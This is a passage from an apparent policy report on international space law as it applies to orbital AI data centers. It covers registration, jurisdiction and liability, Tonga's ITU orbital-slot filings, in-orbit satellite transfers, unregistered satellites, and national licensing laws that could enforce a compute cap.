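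When Colombia ratified the Outer Space Treaty in 2024, it declared that a segment of the geostationary orbit was part of Colombia. A satellite in this orbit, high above the equator, keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and stays over one spot. If the claim were valid, Colombia could assert territorial jurisdiction over satellites there, whoever had registered them. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States* records objections from ten states, including the United States, Russia and Japan. Nine cited the ban on national appropriation in Article II, while Sweden objected more generally that the declaration was incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

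### Why another state may not seize or disable a satellite

A government may not capture a foreign satellite or disable its chips just because it is certain the satellite is running a forbidden training job. The state of registry has control over the satellite, and another government's right to make rules for a company does not include a right to use force against property under that state's control. Under Article VIII, ownership also does not change when an object is in space or returns to Earth. If the satellite came down in another country, that country would have to return it to the state of registry.

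The Rescue Agreement of 1968 covers the return of astronauts and space objects. Under the agreement, a state that finds a hazardous space object on its territory can require the launching authority, usually the state responsible for the launch, to remove the danger, and can direct the work. This rule applies to objects that have come down, and does not permit anyone to disable a satellite in orbit.

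Other rules also limit what states may do to another state's satellite. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty gives all states the freedom to use space. Article III applies the UN Charter there, including its ban on the use of force, and Article IX requires states to have due regard for one another's interests. Self-defence and a decision of the Security Council are possible exceptions. International law also permits countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, meant to make another state stop breaking its obligations. Countermeasures would be of little use against a state that had never joined the cap agreement, because a training run would breach no duty it owed under that agreement.

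### A satellite with connections to three states

A company from state A owns a satellite and buys a launch from a rocket company in state B. Once in orbit, the satellite is run by an operator from a control room in state C. Suppose first that a state counts as procuring a launch when its company buys one, and that the states concerned agree that A will register the satellite.

| State | Launching state? | May register? | Jurisdiction once A registers | Liable for damage? |
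|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the owner's state | Yes, it procures the launch | Yes | The satellite and the owner | Yes |
| B, the launch site | Yes, the launch is from its territory | Yes | The rocket company and launch site, but not the satellite | Yes |
| C, the operator's state | Only if it helps to procure the launch | Only if it is a launching state | The operator and the control room | Only if it is a launching state |

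If a fragment of the satellite fell on a fourth state and did $10 million of damage, that state could demand the full amount from B without proving fault. B could then ask A for a contribution. If the satellite instead collided with one of the fourth state's satellites, the fourth state would first have to prove fault.

To stop a training run, A could give orders about the satellite and C could give orders to the people operating it. B's best chance would be to refuse to allow the launch. After the launch, B would remain liable for damage for as long as the satellite stayed in orbit, but would have no general right to decide what the satellite computed.

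If only a government can procure a launch, neither A nor C is a launching state. B is then the only state that may register the satellite under the convention, so it gains jurisdiction over a data center it may not want to supervise. C could change this by signing the launch contract itself, which would make it a launching state and let it agree with B to become the state of registry. A company that wanted its satellite on C's register would have a reason to ask C's government to sign.

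### Which states have joined the treaties

These rules bind a state as treaty law only if it has joined the treaty in question. On 1 January 2025, the Outer Space Treaty had 116 parties, the Rescue Agreement and the Liability Convention 100 each, the Registration Convention 76, and the Moon Agreement 17, according to the *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) from COPUOS, the UN's space committee. Later in 2025, Latvia and Malaysia joined the Outer Space Treaty, bringing it to 118 parties, and Ecuador and Malaysia joined the Registration Convention, bringing it to 78.

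About 40 parties to the Outer Space Treaty have not joined the Registration Convention, so they have no duty under it to register their satellites. Israel has joined the Outer Space Treaty and the Liability Convention but not the Registration Convention. The Dutch Treaty Database lists Iran and Singapore as having signed the Registration Convention without ratifying it.

The gaps in treaty membership are especially large in Africa. Space Hubs Africa's *African States and International Space Treaties* counts 18 African states that operate satellites. Of these, 13 have not ratified the Registration Convention, and nine are not parties to the Outer Space Treaty. A state that has joined the Outer Space Treaty but not the convention can still keep a national register, and the treaty's Article VIII gives it jurisdiction over the satellites it enters there. Another government would have to show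 that the rules in Articles VI and VIII bind the nine non-parties as customary law.

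## Tonga's claims to orbital slots, 1987 to 2023

A government can also become involved with a satellite that it neither launches nor registers. Satellites need radio frequencies, and a communications satellite in geostationary orbit also needs a position where its signals will not interfere with those of nearby satellites. States claim both through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio. In 1990 Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people with no satellites of its own, claimed sixteen geostationary positions, or slots, to rent to foreign companies.

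Van Fossen (1999), in *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture*, compares the business to a flag of convenience, under which a state registers foreign-owned ships for a fee. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a state has jurisdiction over a ship that flies its flag, but claiming a slot does not make it the state of registry of the satellite that later occupies the slot.

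### How a state claims a slot

Only states can file claims with the ITU, so a company needs a government to file for it. *Paralysis by Phantom* (Lyall 1996) describes the procedure. The government notifies the ITU that it intends to assign certain frequencies, and where necessary a geostationary position, to an operator. ITU staff check the notice against a table of which services may use which frequencies, and against the Master International Frequency Register, which lists earlier claims. They inform other governments, try to settle any conflicts, and enter the assignment in the register.

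A state that files early gains priority. If another state later plans a satellite that might interfere, it has to work out with the first state how both systems can operate. Lyall considers "first come, first served" an overstatement, because the first state must still try to accommodate the newcomer. But the newcomer is under more pressure to make concessions, even if the earlier satellite exists only on paper.

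In 1990 the ITU charged no fee for this priority and did not check whether the state or its customer could afford a satellite. A state could file up to nine years before the satellite went into service. By the usual estimate, geostationary satellites on the same frequencies had to be two degrees apart, which left room for 180 positions around the orbit. Satellites on different frequencies can share a position, so this was not a fixed limit, but slots with a view of both Asia and North America were scarce and valuable.

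### Sixteen claims and a settlement

The idea came from Mats Nilson, an American who had been chief strategic planner at Intelsat, the intergovernmental organization that provided international satellite communications. In the early 1980s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite communications in the United States, granted Nilson a licence for two slots. It withdrew the licence in January 1985 because his company did not have enough money to use them. The ITU did not require applicants to show that they could pay to use their slots. In 1987 Nilson began lobbying King Taufa'ahau Tupou IV of Tonga to file for slots.

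Friendly Islands Satellite Communications, better known as Tongasat, was founded on 16 February 1989 as Tonga's exclusive agent in satellite matters for fifty years. Nilson and another American each owned 20 percent. The king's daughter, Princess Pilolevu, owned 40 percent and soon acquired another 20. On 23 March 1990 Tonga filed for its sixteen slots, almost 9 percent of the notional 180. Nilson expected each slot to bring in about $2 million a year, for a yearly total of $32 million from the sixteen.

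Five Intelsat members protested that Tonga was hoarding slots for speculative profit, and in August 1990 Intelsat asked the ITU to change its rules. Colombia objected that the practice violated the principle of equitable access to orbits, according to Galeriu's *"Paper Satellites" and the Free Use of Outer Space* (2018). Galeriu concludes that Tonga broke no explicit provision of the Radio Regulations, the ITU's binding rules on radio use, although many people thought it had violated the spirit of space law.

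The ITU referred the filing back to Tonga, and in June 1991 the two sides settled. Tonga kept six slots, with rights until 1999, and gave up its other claims. It soon added three more slots, and its total of nine was the sixth-largest holding, behind those of the United States, the United Kingdom, the former Soviet Union, China and Japan.

### Rimsat and the Russian satellites

One of Tongasat's first customers was Rimsat, a company managed from Fort Wayne, Indiana, and incorporated in Nevis, a Caribbean tax haven. Rimsat leased two slots for ten years. It agreed to pay $1.2 million at the start, $1.5 million for each satellite and $100,000 a month. Tongasat and the Tongan government were to share the money equally.

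Rimsat got its satellites from Russia, whose space industry was desperate for money after the collapse of the Soviet Union. Informcosmos, a commercial space organization in Moscow, agreed to supply seven for $130 million, less than a third of Western prices. Three were Gorizonts, an established type of communications satellite. In August 1993 the Russians moved an older Gorizont, renamed Tonga Star 1, to Tonga's slot at 134 degrees east. They launched Rimsat 1 to 130 degrees east in November 1993 and Rimsat 2 to 142.5 degrees east in May 1994, both from Baikonur in Kazakhstan.

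Rimsat soon ran out of money. In December 1994 Nilson and the company's dismissed lawyer, both from the founders' circle, asked a court in Nevis to put Rimsat into receivership. Two months later the managers in Fort Wayne filed for bankruptcy in Indiana, where the court refused to recognize the Nevis ruling. Informcosmos had already moved one Gorizont out of its Tongan slot because Rimsat was late with its payments.

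In September 1995 the Russians took over the other two satellites, which they controlled from their own ground station. They transferred them to Intersputnik, an intergovernmental satellite organization based in Moscow, and told Rimsat's Asian customers to negotiate new contracts or lose their service. Some were cut off until they paid. Rimsat's bankruptcy trustee said the company had paid the full $20 million for the two satellites, while the Russians said it was fifteen months behind on its lease payments. A US federal court had barred the takeover on 30 August. The Russians replied that no American court had jurisdiction over them, and protests from the US State Department had no effect.

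Tonga had little influence on any of this. Tongasat cancelled Rimsat's remaining leases and in October 1995 signed a cooperation agreement with Intersputnik. The venture also earned the kingdom much less than Nilson had forecast. Van Fossen found that Tongasat paid about $636,000 into a government trust fund in 1994 and $492,000 in 1995.

### Disputes over occupied slots

Tonga's priority was also hard to enforce. In 1992 a private Indonesian company bought an eight-year-old satellite and moved it to 134 degrees east, one of the slots the ITU had let Tonga keep. After three months of unsuccessful diplomacy, Tonga threatened to put a satellite in an Indonesian slot and jam Indonesia's communications. The two governments met at the ITU in Geneva in October 1993 and agreed to share the slot for the remaining life of the Indonesian satellite, which they expected to be five or six months.

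Tonga held that the agreement to share the slot ended in October 1995, while Indonesia held that it had no time limit. In 1996 Tonga complained that a transmitter on Sumatra was jamming the slot, which Indonesia denied. Talks in Sydney broke down in February 1997. Both countries eventually adjusted their satellites so that they could operate side by side.

A dispute with China ended more profitably for Tonga. In July 1994 a Chinese-backed satellite, Apstar 1, arrived one degree away from Rimsat 1, close enough to risk interference. Tonga and Japan both protested, and in September the owners agreed to move Apstar 1 to 138 degrees east. Tonga also held that slot, which it had leased to an American company that never used it, so Tonga now collected rent from Apstar 1's owners.

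Nilson once complained to NASA that American satellites were encroaching on Tonga's territory, but Article II of the Outer Space Treaty rules out national territory in space. Tonga did have priority in coordination, which it could defend by negotiating, complaining to the ITU or threatening to cause interference itself.

### An old satellite in a valuable slot

A state would lose its claim if it did not start using its frequencies in time. Satellite Today's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* explains that a state had up to nine years if it began the process before 22 November 1997, and up to seven if it began later. By the early 2000s some of Tonga's claims were close to expiring.

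In 2002 Tongasat bought Comstar D-4, an American communications satellite launched in February 1981. It renamed the satellite Esiafi-1 and moved it to 70 degrees east. At 21, the satellite was older than most satellites get, and it no longer held a steady position over the equator. Tongasat hired the American company General Dynamics to operate it from Las Cruces, New Mexico. Roger Rusch, an American satellite consultant, suspected that Tonga had salvaged the satellite only to keep the slot. Jorge Christensen, a Canadian consultant, gave Tongasat credit for trying to use one of its slots and pointed out that every country faces the same deadlines.

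### Who had jurisdiction over the satellites

Van Fossen calls one of the Gorizonts "Tonga-registered", referring to Tonga's claim at the ITU. Only a launching state could have entered the satellite in a national register of space objects. The Soviet Union or Russia had launched the Gorizonts, and the United States had launched Comstar D-4. All three states were parties to the Registration Convention, so they had a duty to register the satellites. Van Fossen does not record whether Russia registered those it supplied to Rimsat.

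Tonga was unlikely to qualify as a launching state. It did not launch the satellites, and none was launched from its territory. Even if a state "procures" a launch when one of its companies buys it, a Nevis company run from Indiana bought the Russian launches. Tongasat owned Esiafi-1, but bought it 21 years after its launch.

Tonga also had no treaty duty to keep a register. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that Tonga succeeded to the Outer Space Treaty in June 1971, after independence from Britain. But in January 2020 it still had not joined the Registration Convention or the Liability Convention, according to COPUOS.

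Tonga was a party to the Outer Space Treaty, so Article VI applied to it. Its responsibility is clearest for Esiafi-1, because a Tongan company owned the satellite and, on the nationality and jurisdiction readings, ran a "national activity" of Tonga. On the jurisdiction reading, the United States was also responsible, because an American company controlled the satellite from New Mexico. Tonga's link to the Rimsat satellites was a lease and a set of frequencies. Lyall treats the licensing of frequencies as one of the main ways states carry out their duty to supervise under Article VI, which suggests that a filing state should at least supervise how the operator uses them. Van Fossen found that Tonga had no effective control over the satellites in its slots or the companies that ran them.

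Suppose Rimsat 1 had carried AI chips and its operator had started a forbidden training run. Tonga could have cancelled the lease and withdrawn the frequencies, leaving the operator without protection from interference. That might have ruined a television business, but it would not have stopped the chips. The Russians could have switched them off by sending the satellite a command. Their takeover of the satellite in 1995 depended on their ground station, and neither the American court's ruling nor Tonga's claim to the slot prevented it.

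The Tongan case is better evidence of how a market in lenient states can start. Nilson had lost his American licence over a financial test, and he moved to a country that had no such test. Other companies soon made similar moves. GE Americom, a large American satellite operator, left the FCC's process and turned to Gibraltar for help in obtaining twelve slots. Orion Asia Pacific used the Marshall Islands, partly to avoid American limits on foreign ownership. The filing states needed hardly any staff or equipment, and Tongasat had six employees.

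A compute cap could give operators a similar motive to look for a lenient state. But Tonga's customers were mainly paying for priority in the crowded geostationary orbit, and a data center in low Earth orbit would not need a slot there. The customers' willingness to pay Tonga is therefore weak evidence of how many companies would move to escape a cap.

### The ITU's response to speculative filings

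By the mid-1990s engineers and lawyers were using the term "paper satellites" for systems that existed only in ITU filings. Lyall describes the damage they did. Operators with real plans had to negotiate with the filers, sometimes making real concessions in exchange for changes to a satellite that did not exist. Some probably gave up because they could not tell whether an earlier filing was genuine. ITU staff had to process every claim, and the backlog delayed everyone.

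Governments discussed two main remedies. One was due diligence, which required states to show that a project was real, for example by giving dates for building and launching the satellite. Lyall saw a weakness in relying on the same governments that had filed carelessly before, since some of them lacked the expertise to check an entrepreneur's claims. The other was a fee. Under one proposal, a state would pay a deposit based on 2 percent of the cost of each satellite and get it back once the system was working.

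The ITU adopted versions of both, but its fees are far below the proposed deposit. Galeriu reports that the ITU began charging in 1999 to recover some of its costs, and that by 2017 fees ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of euros. Fees of that size are unlikely to deter someone who hopes to rent out a slot for $2 million a year. The due-diligence rules require states to name the satellite's manufacturer and the launch company, with contract dates. According to the ITU, a state can submit this information as late as 30 days after its seven years end, so the requirement helps remove dead filings but does not stop states from making them.

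The seven-year deadline has had more effect. Under the rules in the ITU's *Application of Nos. 11.44/11.44.1 of the Radio Regulations* (2024), the organization cancels a claim unless the state brings the frequencies into use and notifies the ITU within seven years. In 2009 the ITU asked states to remove unused entries from the register and began to investigate suspicious ones. Galeriu reports that 145 satellite networks came off the register as a result, 45 percent of those investigated. In 2012 governments defined "bringing into use" for a geostationary slot as keeping a satellite there for 90 days in a row that can transmit or receive on the claimed frequencies.

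The ITU had to decide how firmly to apply the deadline to two Iranian claims. It doubted whether Iran had ever launched a satellite for the first, Zohreh-1, but was unwilling to contradict a government's statement that one was in service. It cancelled the claim on the ground that Iran had suspended use for more than two years. For the second, Zohreh-2, the ITU suspected that a series of other satellites had occupied the position to make the claim look active, but it accepted Iran's word and kept the claim on the register. France and Saudi Arabia, which had plans for nearby positions, had to share the frequencies with Iran.

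An old satellite can also satisfy the 90-day rule, so a state could still do what Tonga did with Esiafi-1. The reforms include no test of whether the filing state can supervise the operator. Lyall proposed that the ITU send back filings from states not competent to supervise the operator, to prevent companies from using a small state as a "post-box", but he expected to wait a long time for such a rule.

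Large constellations in low orbit created another problem, because a state could put a claim for thousands of satellites into use by launching one. Under Resolution 35, the ITU now applies deployment milestones to such systems in certain frequency bands. An operator must have 10 percent of the satellites in orbit two years after the seven-year period ends, 50 percent after five years and all of them after seven. If it misses the first milestone, the ITU cuts the claim to ten times the number in orbit.

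### SpaceX's filing through Tonga

In October 2023 Tonga filed for a network called Esiafi II, named after the old satellite. The filing covered 29,988 satellites at altitudes of 350 to 614 kilometres, using W-band, a range of very high radio frequencies. De Selding reported in *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network* that the American company SpaceX was behind the filing and had apparently never filed through Tonga before. Forrester (2023) reported in *SpaceX applies for 29,988 new satellites* that SpaceX had gone through Tongasat.

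The satellites were probably ones that SpaceX was already planning under American rules. The company had asked the FCC for permission to operate 29,988 satellites as the second generation of Starlink, its internet service, and the highest of these were also to fly at 614 kilometres. The identical number of satellites suggests that SpaceX used Tonga to claim extra frequencies for them.

SpaceX has since obtained W-band frequencies from the United States. In January 2026 the FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026) raised the number of second-generation satellites SpaceX may operate to 15,000, allowed them to receive W-band signals, and deferred a decision on the other 14,988. The order names the United States as the responsible administration and requires SpaceX to report on collision risks and failed satellites twice a year. Fierce Network's *SpaceX files FCC request for 100,000 Starlink satellites*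 reports that SpaceX has also asked the FCC for W-band and higher frequencies for a third generation of 100,000 satellites. Tonga has until October 2030 to bring its Esiafi II claim into use, unless it withdraws the claim. Tonga's filing did not free SpaceX from American regulation, because SpaceX is an American company and still needed the FCC's permission to operate the constellation.

### E-Space's filings through Rwanda and France

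Rwanda made an even larger claim with its filing for a constellation called Cinnamon-937, which the ITU received on 21 September 2021, according to Fourmilab's *Rwanda Files to Operate 327,320 Satellite Constellation* (2021). Space Intel Report found that the filing surprised even the heads of the African Union's and South Africa's space agencies. Rwanda's space agency said it wanted to secure future launches and make the country a hub for the continent, as quoted in Space in Africa's *Rwanda has submitted ITU filing for 27 orbital shells of 327,320 satellites* (2021).

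The company behind the plan was E-Space, founded by the satellite entrepreneur Greg Wyler. Advanced Television's *Wyler now involved with 400,000+ satellites* (2023) reports that E-Space launched three test satellites in May 2022 on a Rocket Lab rocket from New Zealand. New Zealand was therefore a launching state, but Rwanda did not become one by filing with the ITU. In November 2022 Saudi Arabia added E-Space to what it called its satellite registry, which allowed the company to carry communications there but did not register a space object under Article VIII.

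In June 2023 E-Space filed through France for a second constellation, Semaphore-C, with 116,640 satellites. De Selding reported in *E-Space registers 116,640-satellite C-band network with ITU through France* that the company had scaled back the Rwandan network, although E-Space said it remained committed to that filing. Rwanda has until September 2028 to bring Cinnamon-937 into use. If the milestones apply to the network's frequencies, keeping the full claim would require 32,732 satellites in orbit by September 2030, more than twice as many as the FCC has authorized for SpaceX's second generation.

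| Filing | State that filed | Satellites claimed | Party to the Outer Space Treaty? | Party to the Registration Convention in January 2020? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esiafi II (SpaceX) | Tonga | 29,988 | Yes | No |
| Cinnamon-937 (E-Space) | Rwanda | 327,320 | No, signed only | No |
| Semaphore-C (E-Space) | France | 116,640 | Yes | Yes |

Rwanda signed the Outer Space Treaty on the day it opened for signature in 1967 but has never ratified it, so Article VI does not bind Rwanda as treaty law. France has joined both treaties and requires its operators to get a licence under a national space law, but E-Space, which has its European headquarters in Toulouse, still filed in France.

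## How operators and states have chosen, changed and avoided registries since the 1990s

A filing with the ITU does not determine which state will register the satellite, and the Registration Convention has no rule for a satellite that a foreign company buys after launch. Governments have handled these questions case by case, mostly in short diplomatic notes to the United Nations. They disagree about which states count as launching states, and some have claimed control of a satellite while denying liability for it.

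### Hong Kong's satellites pass from Britain to China

Before 1997 Britain registered the communications satellites of two Hong Kong companies, AsiaSat and APT. Britain had jurisdiction over one of them, Apstar 1, even though it had moved in 1994 into a slot claimed by Tonga at 138 degrees east. Britain's entry for the satellite in a United Nations document gives that position under the heading "space objects launched by the United Kingdom", although the satellite took off from Xichang in China. The British government apparently accepted that Britain became a launching state when a Hong Kong company bought a launch.

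China took over Hong Kong on 1 July 1997. In a note of 27 March 1998, which the United Nations published in *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (1998), Britain reported that the satellites AsiaSat-1, AsiaSat-2, Apstar 1 and Apstar 1A had left its register on the day of the handover. China sent a matching note the same day, published in the same series (1998). The satellites were now on Hong Kong's register, and China had become the state of registry. China could register them under the convention because all four were launched from Xichang, which already made it a launching state.

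The rules for the owners stayed much the same. Britain had extended its Outer Space Act to Hong Kong in 1990, and Hong Kong turned the extension into a local ordinance, according to the Hong Kong Yearbook's *Satellite Communications*.

The two companies' satellites changed registries because sovereignty over Hong Kong changed, not because the companies sought a new registry. But the case shows that two launching states can move a satellite between registers without amending any treaty. It also shows that the public record can lag behind such a move, since for almost nine months anyone who consulted the UN's register would have approached the wrong government.

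Neither note mentions liability. Britain could not have transferred it anyway, because the Liability Convention has no procedure for a state to stop being a launching state.

### New Skies and delivery in orbit

In 1998 Intelsat moved several of its satellites to New Skies Satellites, a new company incorporated in the Netherlands. New Skies later acquired two more, NSS-6 and NSS-7, from the American manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Lockheed Martin bought the launches from the French company Arianespace, which launched both satellites from French Guiana in 2002. New Skies took delivery once they were in orbit.

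The UN's online index listed the two satellites as unregistered and marked them "for Netherlands". The Dutch government objected in its *Note verbale dated 29 July 2003* (2003). It denied being the launching state or the state of registry, because people outside Dutch jurisdiction had launched the satellites and put them into position. But it accepted international responsibility for their operation under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty and claimed jurisdiction and control over them under Article VIII.

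On this view, the Netherlands had authority over both satellites but no duty to pay for damage they caused. Delivery in orbit therefore separated authority from liability, which the Registration Convention normally keeps together. The Dutch claim had a weak point, because jurisdiction under Article VIII depends on registration and the Netherlands had just denied being the state of registry.

The Dutch government later set up a registry with a separate "national part". It listed seven satellites there in a note of June 2009, published in the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities* (2010). For this it relied on Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, a general promise to share information, rather than on the Registration Convention. Six of the seven satellites belonged to New Skies. One of those six, NSS-703, was the former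 Intelsat 703, as the United Nations' record of a later Dutch note (2011) indicates, so the government treated satellites inherited from Intelsat like new ones. Delivery in orbit can follow soon after launch. NSS-9 took off on 12 February 2009 and was legally transferred 34 days later.

The seventh satellite was Delft University of Technology's Delfi-C3, launched from India in 2008. The Dutch list shows no transfer for it, so delivery in orbit cannot explain why the government left it out of the part of the registry that falls under the convention. The government seems to have taken the narrow view that a state does not "procure" a launch merely because one of its universities buys it. Britain had treated launches bought by Hong Kong companies differently.

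Britain has also denied being a launching state. *Unregistered Satellites Hall of Shame* (1994), a list that the astronomer Jonathan McDowell was still revising in 2014, includes four satellites of Inmarsat, a maritime communications organization based in London. Inmarsat was intergovernmental when it launched them and later became a private company. Britain acknowledged the satellites but denied that it was their launching state or state of registry, which McDowell thinks it obviously was. He assigned these four and the two New Skies satellites to France, whose rockets had carried them, arguing that a launching state that does not want the responsibility should make sure another state takes it. France had not registered any of the six.

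### Which state registers in practice

The United States reads the convention much more loosely than the Netherlands does. In a note in the same United Nations series (September 2025), it stated that it was "not necessarily a launching State" for every object it registers. It described this as a long-standing practice that helps the treaties work. An object that the United States registers without being a launching state has no state of registry in the convention's sense. Other governments have a practical reason to accept the practice, because the satellite might otherwise not be registered at all.

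*Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023), a study by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), draws on answers from officials of 46 states and the European Space Agency about how they decide which state will register a satellite. The answers are anonymous and self-reported.

Many officials said their state registers a satellite if the state, or a company under its jurisdiction, has "hands on the joystick". One state had changed its law so that registration depends on its authority over the company controlling the satellite, rather than on control of the satellite itself. Others look at who owns or financed the satellite, who licensed it, and whether the government can supervise the operator. Some refuse to register anything unless they are a launching state.

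States with launch sites generally don't want to register foreign customers' satellites. A few have done so as a last resort, to avoid an "orphan satellite" that no state has registered. To prevent this, some governments require an agreed state of registry before they authorize a launch, and some launch companies require one before they accept a customer. An operator therefore has some choice of registry, but at least one government must agree, usually before launch.

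Finding a registry can be harder after a satellite is sold in orbit. Some governments remove a satellite from their register when a foreign company buys it, and one requires a letter from the buyer promising that the new state will register it. If the buyer's state was not a launching state, its law may forbid it to register the satellite, leaving the old state of registry with a satellite it can no longer easily supervise. One government told UNOOSA that a sale had surprised it because the companies had not informed it. Aoki (2010) had already found that a state of registry often cannot revoke a licence or impose a penalty when someone misuses a satellite, because the state has no control over the operator.

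### What the General Assembly recommends

The UN General Assembly has addressed these problems in two resolutions. Resolution 59/115, adopted in December 2004, recommends that states consider passing laws to authorize and supervise the space activities of companies under their jurisdiction. It also encourages agreements between states that launch together. It only invites states to tell the UN's space committee how they handle the sale of satellites in orbit, and to consider harmonizing those practices.

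Resolution 62/101, of December 2007, recommends that when several states take part in a launch, the state responsible for operating the satellite under Article VI should register it. If they have not agreed on a registry beforehand, the state with the launch site should contact the others to agree on one. If supervision of a satellite changes while it is in orbit, the state of registry could send the UN the date of the change, the name of the new owner or operator, and any change in the satellite's position or function. If there is no state of registry, the state responsible for the operator under Article VI could send this information. That would suit the Dutch position on New Skies, because a state can report a satellite it supervises without admitting that it launched it.

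Both resolutions are recommendations and do not bind anyone, although the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) reprints them in the same volume as the space treaties. Neither requires a state to move a satellite to a new register or releases a launching state from liability. UNOOSA has since produced a standard form with an optional section for changes of supervision. Its *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices* (2025) still lists transfers of ownership in orbit among the subjects on which practice needs to develop.

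### How many satellites are unregistered

The most careful public count of unregistered payloads is in *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations*, by McDowell, Jakhu and Jasani. They compared the payloads launched up to the end of 2016 with the registration documents the UN had received by 1 December 2017. Payloads are objects with a function of their own, so the count leaves out empty rocket stages and debris. Of 7,575 payloads, 469 (6.2 percent) were unregistered.

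Few of these look like deliberate evasion. An accompanying table, *Unregistered Satellites*, sorts the objects by likely reason. The researchers judged that the launching state had considered 87 of them outside the scope of registration, for example because a satellite came down before the UN register existed or because a small instrument package did not count as a full payload. They classed only 20 as probably deliberate omissions, including Soviet weapons tests and planetary probes that failed to leave Earth orbit.

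More recent figures come from the UN, which keeps an index of satellites and other functional spacecraft and marks those that no state has registered.

| Date of count | Who counted | Share registered |
|---|---|---|
| Launches to the end of 2016 | McDowell and colleagues | 93.8% |
| November 2023 | UNOOSA | About 91% (15,550 of almost 17,000) |
| February 2026 | UNOOSA | About 85% |

The latest figure comes from UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, and an earlier copy of that page gave 88 percent. Rockets had placed about 28,570 satellites in Earth orbit by November 2026, according to the European Space Agency (ESA). If 15 percent of them were still missing from the register, about 4,300 would be unregistered, roughly three times as many as in 2023. The estimate is rough because UNOOSA also counts probes and landers that left Earth orbit.

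The UN's percentages do not separate satellites that states will register late from those they will never register. Delay probably explains part of the fall, since companies now launch thousands of satellites a year. SpaceX launched a group of Starlink satellites on 2 May 2025, and the United Nations entered them in its register five months later, on 3 October. Officials told UNOOSA that "as soon as practicable", the convention's only deadline, can mean anything from days to years.

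A poor registration record is also weak evidence that a state is lenient. In McDowell's figures for launches up to 2011, Norway had registered none of its six satellites, while Luxembourg, a tax-friendly state with a large satellite company, had registered 18 of 19. Some governments gave UNOOSA ordinary reasons for not registering a satellite, such as assuming that another state would do it, thinking that a student satellite did not need it, or still waiting for the operator's data.

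### Is ICEYE-X36 American or Finnish?

In October 2026 the Russian military satellite Kosmos-2612 came within 26 metres of ICEYE-X36, a commercial radar satellite, according to tracking data cited in The Insider's *Russian military satellite comes within 26 meters of U.S.-Finnish spacecraft* (2026). The company ICEYE was founded in Finland, has an American subsidiary, and supplies satellite intelligence to Ukraine's armed forces.

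Journalists disagreed about which country ICEYE-X36 belonged to. The Insider called it "U.S.-Finnish", while *What's Up With That Russian Spacecraft Closing in on Finland Radar Satellite?* (David, 2026) connected it with Finland. *What's Happening in Space Policy October 18-24, 2026* (Smith, 2026) and Aviation Week's *Russian Satellite Maneuvers In Close Proximity of Iceye Satellite* described it as "U.S.-registered". Public satellite catalogues also differ, with a *Spacecraft information* page listing the United States as the owner and SatNOGS's *ICEYE-X36* page giving Finland as the country of origin.

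Jurisdiction under Article VIII depends on which state's register lists the satellite, and one company's satellites can be on different registers. Finland registered ICEYE-X38 and named the United States as the other launching state in a note in the United Nations' registration series (2025). X38 flew on the same rocket as ICEYE-X36 in March 2024. Since the rocket took off from California, the United States was also a launching state for X36 and could have registered it.

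But "U.S.-registered" could loosely mean licensed by the FCC. The FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* shows that ICEYE's American subsidiary applied in July 2026 to launch and operate another satellite. An FCC licence does not put a satellite on a register under Article VIII, so the press label does not establish that the United States registered X36. If it did, the United States has jurisdiction and control over X36, while Finland has jurisdiction and control over the almost identical X38.

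### Swarm launches from India without permission

An operator may try to avoid its own regulator by launching from another country. Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, wanted to test four communications satellites called SpaceBEEs, each about the size of a paperback book. The FCC refused permission in December 2017 because it doubted that tracking systems could follow such small objects reliably enough to help avoid collisions. Swarm launched them anyway on an Indian rocket on 12 January 2018.

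The FCC investigated Swarm and found violations besides the unauthorized launch, including more than a week of unlicensed radio transmissions between the satellites and ground stations in the state of Georgia. In a December 2018 settlement, Swarm admitted the unauthorized launch, paid a $900,000 penalty and accepted a period of closer oversight, during which it had to notify the FCC before further launches.

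Launching from India did not protect Swarm from American law. The company, its staff and some of its antennas were in the United States, and it needed further FCC licences to build a business. It later received them, and SpaceX bought the company in 2021. A compute regulator would have similar power over an American company that launched its chips from abroad, if the law required permission for what the chips did.

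But the FCC acted only after the launch, and the satellites stayed in orbit. Commissioner Michael O'Rielly thought the penalty was probably too small to deter others, though he expected the bad publicity to help. The case is also weaker evidence about jurisdiction based on nationality than it first appears, because Swarm worked from American soil and territorial jurisdiction would have been enough for much of the FCC's case. A company of American nationals with its offices and antennas abroad would have been a harder test of that jurisdiction.

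### National laws that follow the operator

Many national space laws deal with that harder case by requiring the state's own nationals to hold a licence wherever they operate. Britain's Outer Space Act 1986 applies to the space activities of British nationals and companies incorporated in the United Kingdom, "whether carried on in the United Kingdom or elsewhere". They need a licence to launch a satellite, procure a launch, operate a satellite or carry on any other activity in outer space. Since 2021 a newer law has covered activities carried out from Britain, while the 1986 Act still covers what British companies do overseas.

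Under the British Act, a licence can also require the company to let officials inspect its equipment. If a company operates without a licence or breaks the conditions of its licence, the government can order it to stop or to dispose of the satellite, and can ask a court to enforce the order. The company must normally indemnify the government against claims from other states. A British company gains little by asking another state to register its satellite, because it still needs the British licence.

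France's space operations law of 2008 uses both territory and nationality to determine who needs authorization. Anyone who launches from French territory needs it, whatever their nationality. French operators also need it to launch from abroad or control a satellite in orbit, and people and companies based in France need it to procure a launch. A company must obtain permission before it transfers control of an authorized satellite, and a French operator needs permission to take over a satellite that France did not previously authorize. The fine for acting without authorization is €200,000, which would be small compared with the cost of a large orbital data center.

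Luxembourg tries to attract foreign operators. In 2016 it began offering money and legal certainty to companies that hoped to mine asteroids, and it bought a stake in Planetary Resources, an American company. Its 2017 law lets companies own the resources they extract in space, but a company must have its registered office and central administration in Luxembourg to obtain a mining authorization. A foreign investor therefore has to set up a company with managers and accounts that Luxembourg's authorities can reach, whereas Tongasat's customers rented a slot.

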